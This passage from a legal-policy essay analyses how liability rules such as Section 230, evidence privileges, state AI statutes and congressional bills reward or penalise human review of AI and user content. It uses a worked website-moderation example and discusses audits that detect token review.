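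The figure is more worrying for a law that relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors, because a person can make better decisions with a machine's help and still be bad at catching its errors. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers trained to distrust the software may start to reject correct results, which could harm the people the decisions are about.

Liability can also discourage human review more easily when the review is poor. The fivefold break-even point in the website example assumed that moderators caught 80% of harmful posts. If moderators deferred to the software and caught only 30%, an increase of about 43% would be enough to cancel the financial benefit of review. Firms therefore have a stronger financial reason to oppose a mandate if it produces inattentive reviewers.

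### Promises of effective oversight

Like a regulator, a firm that buys an AI service cannot easily see whether the provider's human oversight works. The provider could promise to pay a large sum if the oversight fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a September 2026 paper by Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models how large a promised payment courts would have to enforce.

If a client can prove only a share θ of the failures that harm it, a promise to pay the amount of the loss covers only that share on average. To cover the whole loss, the provider must promise 1/θ times as much. Suppose clients could normally prove half of all failures, but their checking software is built on the same AI model the provider uses and misses some of the same failures. If this reduces the share they can prove by a fifth, to 40%, the provider must promise 2.5 times the loss.

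Courts may refuse to enforce a promise that large. English courts can enforce a payment above the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human oversight as such an interest. In the model, the problem can become circular, because clients will not pay for oversight without an enforceable promise to support it, and courts will not recognise an interest in something clients do not pay for.

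The arithmetic is correct, but the trap depends on the doubtful assumption that a promise works as a signal only if it fully compensates the client on average. A provider whose oversight is a sham would have to pay more often than an honest one, so even a smaller promise might help clients tell them apart. Bauer used software to check the proofs of some results. This confirms that those results follow from the assumptions, but not that courts or clients behave as assumed. The model also covers only contracts between a provider and its clients, so it does not show how large fines for poor oversight should be.

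## Reforms that would protect or reward review

Contracts like those in Bauer's model can reward oversight only in dealings between a provider and its clients. Changing what a firm owes to people it has defamed or injured requires changing liability rules.

In the website example, the website pays for 40 of the 200 harmful posts that reviewers let through. To compare reforms, suppose moderators recognised five of those 40 as harmful and approved them anyway. In the other 35 cases they noticed nothing wrong, but the record of their review still helped the victim win. The website pays $350,000 in those 35 cases, which is a penalty for looking, and $50,000 in the other five, which is a penalty for doing nothing about a known danger. A good reform would remove most of the first penalty and keep the second.

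### A Good Samaritan rule for AI text

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* proposes that if an AI developer would not otherwise be liable for its system's design, trying in good faith to remove false statements should not increase its liability. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley base this on Section 230(c)(2), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material. Unlike (c)(1), it applies no matter who created the material, so it could protect a developer that removes text generated by its own AI.

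In the model, this rule stops q1 from rising above q0. If both are 2%, the website expects to pay $40,000 with review and $200,000 without it, so review saves 16 cents per post before subtracting reviewers' wages.

The main weakness is that a simple cap would also cover the five posts that moderators recognised. Removing one of them would save the website only $200 in expected damages (2% of $10,000), instead of the current $10,000. The words "good faith" could exclude these posts from the cap, because a firm that recognises a false accusation and leaves it up is not trying to remove it. With that exclusion, the website would pay full damages for the five posts and 2% of the damages for the other 195. The total of $89,000 would still be less than half of what it would pay without review.

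Henderson and colleagues also warn against reading (c)(2) too broadly. Suppose an AI system mixes quotations from web pages with sentences of its own and leaves out anything offensive. Its developer could argue that the whole design restricts access to objectionable material, and so claim immunity for the sentences the system wrote. Both probabilities would then fall to zero, and review would save nothing. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to stop short of protecting every generative model, but courts have been generous to companies under (c)(2).

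Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh read the provision more narrowly, arguing that "otherwise objectionable" covers only the kinds of speech that telecommunications law traditionally regulated. Henderson and colleagues reply that the text has no such limit, and that defamation was also subject to regulation under that law. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing a new rule for AI text, as the EU did for hosts in Article 7 of the Digital Services Act.

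### Keeping review records out of court

American evidence law already protects some safety improvements a firm makes after an injury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which may limit how the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use OpenAI's new referral policy, also applies to claims that a product was defective. Most states have similar rules.

Suppose the website discovers that its moderators overlook accusations phrased as questions. It retrains them, and they now catch 90% of harmful posts instead of 80%. That halves the number of missed posts and saves $200,000 a year. But if victims of the previous year's 200 missed posts could present the retraining as an admission of fault, their chance of winning (q1) might rise from 20% to 35%, which would cost the website another $300,000. Rule 407 prevents that rise, which makes it safer for the website to improve its detection rate (d).

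The rule has gaps that matter for software. It covers only precautions taken after the plaintiff's own injury. A chatbot may repeat the same false accusation for months, so a repair made after one person's injury often comes before someone else's. Courts generally apply the rule to the repair itself, not to the investigation that led to it. Plaintiffs can also use a repair as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

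A privilege for internal safety reviews would go further. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had examined their own work, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other frankly if plaintiffs could read the results. Defendants in other industries have since asked courts to apply this "self-critical analysis" privilege, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews.

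A strong objection to such privileges is that victims often cannot prove their case without the firm's records. If OpenAI could withhold everything its safety reviewers wrote, the Tumbler Ridge families might never find out whether those reviewers recommended calling the police. In the website example, a complete privilege would have about the same effect as the simple Good Samaritan cap. The website would expect to pay $40,000, and victims could not prove that a moderator had recognised the five posts.

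Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has let lenders test themselves for discrimination, for example by sending people to pose as loan applicants, and keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. But a lender must take appropriate corrective action if it finds a likely violation. The privilege covers only information that the test created, so plaintiffs can still get the ordinary loan files.

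An AI company could have a similar privilege for tests of how often its chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes, provided it acted on the results. The privilege should not cover a complaint about a particular accusation or an employee's decision about a particular user, because both are part of the events in dispute. Arlen and Kraakman's doubt about privileges for companies that police their employees would still apply, since a company may not trust regulators to disregard what they learn.

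### Protection in return for reasonable care

Law professor Danielle Citron and legal commentator Benjamin Wittes proposed in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017) that Section 230 should protect a platform only if it takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its service. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* describes a similar proposal by Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, who thinks that Section 230 already covers the output of generative AI but that developers should have to take preventive measures to get its protection.

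For users' posts, q0 and q1 are both close to zero today. Citron and Wittes' proposal would keep q1 close to zero for a platform that took reasonable care and raise q0 for one that did not. With the example's figures, a website that reviewed nothing would expect to pay $200,000, and one that reviewed carefully would pay nothing. If ordinary negligence law let 10% of victims recover, the website that reviewed nothing would pay $1 million, and review would be worth $1 per post to its owner.

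The cost of proving reasonable care could cancel this benefit. A judge can often decide whether a user wrote a post just by reading the complaint, but usually needs evidence to decide whether moderation was reasonable. If the careful website faced five suits a year and spent $100,000 on each to show how its moderators worked, it would spend $500,000 to avoid $200,000 in damages. Large platforms could afford that more easily than small ones. Cistulli argues in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that broad cuts to the statute would burden start-ups disproportionately, and proposes instead to scale a firm's obligations to its capacity and the risk its system creates.

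A list of approved practices would make the standard easier to apply. For defamation by AI, Henderson and colleagues would replace the question of what anyone at the firm knew with an objective test of whether the developer used standard practices to reduce false statements. Developers that followed agreed best practices would have a safe harbour. Those practices might include human feedback in training and a procedure for correcting persistent errors after a complaint.

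Under the First Amendment, states cannot let public figures win damages without proof of actual malice, so a purely objective test might work only for private figures. Henderson and colleagues suggest the constitutional limits may fit AI less well because software has no state of mind. But they expect courts to treat AI output as protected speech, which would make those limits harder to set aside.

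Citron and Wittes want courts applying a reasonable-care rule to judge a platform's practices as a whole, so that a diligent platform is not liable for every mistake. But a website with excellent practices could also keep its protection after leaving up a post that its moderator knew was libellous. The statute could prevent this by defining reasonable care to include prompt action on posts that moderators recognise as libellous. The website would then pay $50,000 for the five it ignored and nothing for the rest.

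### Defences in state AI laws

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A firm has a defence if it discovers its violation through outside feedback or through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. This provision does not expressly require the firm to fix what it finds, so if a court read it literally, a firm that found a violation and did nothing would still have a defence. Firms also get 60 days to fix a violation after the state attorney general notifies them.

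Utah has a narrower defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots. Since 2025, a supplier can use it in some civil and administrative cases if it has filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot and how the supplier tests it. Following such a policy could raise d without requiring anyone to read a particular conversation, so it creates little evidence about what the supplier knew about any one user.

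Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a better-designed defence than Texas's, because it required a firm to discover a violation and cure it. Suppose a similar defence covered damages in the website example. If an audit found the fault behind 100 of the 200 missed posts, and the website fixed it, the website would owe nothing for those posts and $200,000 for the other 100, the same total it would pay without review. Review would be cheaper than no review only if audits found the causes of more than half the misses.

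Colorado repealed that Act before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The new law removes the old defences and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. In place of the defences, firms get 60 days to cure violations (Byte Back, 2026).

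A cure period that begins with a letter from the attorney general gives a firm little reason to look for faults itself. If such a rule covered the website example, a site with no moderators could wait for the letter, fix the fault and pay nothing, so q0 would be close to zero. A firm that does look may be worse off. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that there is no right to cure a knowing or repeated violation, and that the penalty can reach $20,000 per violation. A site whose moderators recognised five violations and ignored them might therefore owe $100,000.

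That penalizes the site for failing to act, but the same penalty could fall on a firm that has found a fault and is still working out how to fix it. In its comments on the state's draft rules, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected problems, not isolated errors (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). That clarification would help firms that look for faults, but the right to cure is due to end on 1 January 2030 whether or not Colorado makes the change.

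Crenshaw also objects to a presumption in the October draft of the rules. If a manager reads a software-generated score for a job applicant and then rejects the applicant, as the score suggested, the draft presumes that the score materially influenced the decision. That presumption brings the decision under the Act. Crenshaw argues that this removes the incentive for human review, because the Act would apply even if the manager had reached the same conclusion independently.

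The argument is overstated. An employer that let the software decide alone would be covered anyway, so having a manager review the decision adds no duties. The employer can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently considered substantial information. The presumption's main effect is to stop firms from escaping the Act by having someone agree with the software.

California offers more in return for review. Under privacy regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a person was genuinely involved. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A business that uses covered software need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a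 human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026).

These state laws do little about the penalties arising from users' posts and chatbots. Colorado's bill, as introduced, excluded content moderation from the decisions it covered and gave individuals no new right to sue (Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*). The Texas defence applies to penalties that the attorney general seeks, not to a defamed person's claim for damages.

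Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but an earlier lawsuit may delay its enforcement until well after January. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the state's 2024 Act before the state repealed and replaced it. LawFuel reports that the resulting stay also covers the new law, so the state cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has up to 28 days after the state finalises its rules to make that request.

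### The same liability for people and software

A more direct reform would make a firm equally liable whether a person or a program made the decision. The law professor Ryan Abbott argues more generally in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not treat AI and people differently when they do the same work.

Several states have adopted part of this reform. In Utah, a firm accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. A California law in force since January 2026 bars firms that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut amended its discrimination law in October 2026 so that employers cannot use an automated system as a defence, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

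Laws that bar firms from blaming their software may raise q0, the liability risk for a firm without reviewers. They do not make it equal to q1, the risk for a firm with reviewers, where the victim has to prove knowledge. A public figure suing over a chatbot's answer still has to show that someone at the firm doubted the answer, and these laws do not help prove it.

Full equality would require a rule that does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and the amount review saved the website would depend on how strict that rule was. If victims recovered in 2% of cases with or without review, review would save the website $160,000. If they recovered in 20%, review would save $1.6 million by reducing the website's expected payments from $2 million to $400,000.

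The usual objection to strict rules is that firms respond by publishing less. Henderson and colleagues fear that developers would build systems that make only positive statements about people, or none at all, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. Making liability equally low with or without review avoids much of that problem but gives the firm little reason to act on what it finds. In the 2% case, removing a recognised post saves the website only $200.

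The table compares the reforms that would change the damages in the website example. The last column shows how much expected damages fall when the website removes a post that a moderator has recognised as harmful.

| Rule | Without review | With review | Saved by removing a recognised post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200,000 | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Good Samaritan cap or privilege with no exceptions | $200,000 | $40,000 | $200 |
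| Cap or privilege that excludes recognised posts left up | $200,000 | $89,000 | $10,000 |
| Reasonable care, judged only on overall practices | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reasonable care, including action on recognised posts | $200,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Equal liability at 2% | $200,000 | $40,000 | $200 |
| Equal liability at 20% | $2 million | $400,000 | $2,000 |

Every reform in the table makes the reviewed website cheaper to run than the unreviewed one, before counting wages. Only the two that treat recognised posts separately also keep the full $10,000 incentive to act on those posts. Uniform strict liability would keep it too, but websites would remove more lawful posts.

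### Bills in Congress

Four bills from 2025 would change these incentives in different directions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would protect an AI developer from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation and keep it up to date. The act would lower q1 for the developer in these cases but leave the professional liable. This would encourage the developer to sell through doctors but give it much less reason to help them catch the software's errors.

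The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defects. Like the EU's product liability directive, it would narrow the gap between q0 and q1, because a defect can exist whether or not an employee noticed it.

In November, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act. It would require large social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable injury or death. A platform that failed would lose Section 230's protection against the resulting claims. The bill applies Citron and Wittes' idea to one function and one type of harm. It would reward platforms for having people test their feeds, though plaintiffs could use the testers' reports to show that an injury was foreseeable.

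A bill that Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced in December would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Its supporters hope the deadline will force Congress to agree on a replacement. If Congress failed to do so, courts would have to decide again whether moderating a website makes its owner a publisher. They might follow New York's lenient decision in *Lunney*, but they could also bring back the penalty on partial review from the Prodigy case.

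None of the four appears to have passed, and Mills reported in October 2026 that there was still no federal AI law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A narrower measure, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and protects platforms that remove material in good faith. The removal duty starts with the victim's request, so employing reviewers does not increase it.

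Congress could also override the state laws. The Trump administration has pressed for federal law to displace state AI rules, and according to LawFuel, it is unclear whether Colorado's statute would survive such a challenge. If a federal law displaced the state rules without adding its own defence, it would remove the rewards for review along with the duties.

### Detecting token review

Any rule that rewards review also rewards the appearance of review. Suppose the website has a Good Samaritan cap that excludes recognised posts. With careful moderators who catch 80% of harmful posts, it expects to pay $89,000. If it replaced them with people who barely looked, caught 30% and recognised nothing they let through, it would expect to pay for 2% of 700 posts, or $140,000. Careful review would therefore save the website only $51,000, or about five cents per post, which is unlikely to cover the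 extra wages. Switching to token review would cause the public another $5 million of harm.

A statute therefore has to define review in terms that someone can check. Colorado's new law, as summarized by Holland & Knight (2026), gives one definition, which applies when someone appeals an automated decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, understand how the system works, consider primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output.

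The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the state's August draft, would require firms to keep a record of each review, including the reviewer's identity and training, time stamps, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. The rules would bar managers from steering reviewers or retaliating against them, and would bar the use of software to assist in the review. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be a subordinate of the person who made the original decision.

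SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, replied that competence and authority matter more than organisational separation. That seems right for small firms, where everyone may report to the same manager. But reviewers have only formal authority over their own manager's decision if overruling it would hurt their careers, so they still need some protection against retaliation.

Each of these measures has a weakness. Time stamps can expose a four-second review, but a reviewer can leave a page open for two minutes without reading it. Written reasons can be copied from a template. The August draft treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful, which is reasonable for a single appeal but would not work as a target. In the website example, careful moderators approve 99.92% of posts and token ones approve 99.97%, because nearly all posts are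 lawful. A regulator could not distinguish the two groups by their rejection rates, and a rejection quota would make moderators reject lawful posts.

Testing the reviewers is more informative. An auditor could slip 100 known harmful posts into the queue and count how many the moderators stop. If they stopped 80, their true catch rate for such posts would probably be between about 71% and 87%, easily distinguishing them from a team that catches 30%. Random samples of ordinary posts are much less useful because they contain so few harmful ones. The auditor would have to choose the test posts, since a firm could pick easy ones. The test would also need to include lawful posts that look suspicious, to check that moderators were not rejecting everything.

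The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asks for objective indicators of human involvement, such as the authority to consider other factors and to reject a recommendation. These indicators are useful to firms, which can document them in advance. But they only describe what reviewers are allowed to do, so a defence against liability should also require a test with planted posts to measure what reviewers catch.

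It is less clear who should run such tests. An attorney general's office is unlikely to have enough staff to test every firm. Under a 2026 law, SB 813, California will certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, according to Mills. Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the firm they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment with auditors who checked factories for pollution in Gujarat, India. When auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A state could assign auditors of human review in the same way.

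The audit results would also be evidence. Colorado's August draft requires detailed records of each review but repeatedly states in its examples that a review does not prevent liability under other laws. A firm would thus have to document its reviewers' mistakes without getting any protection. A privilege like the one for lenders' self-tests would suit audits of the reviewers. The firm could keep a poor catch rate out of a victim's lawsuit if it promptly corrected the cause, but the victim could still obtain the record of how a moderator handled the post that harmed them.
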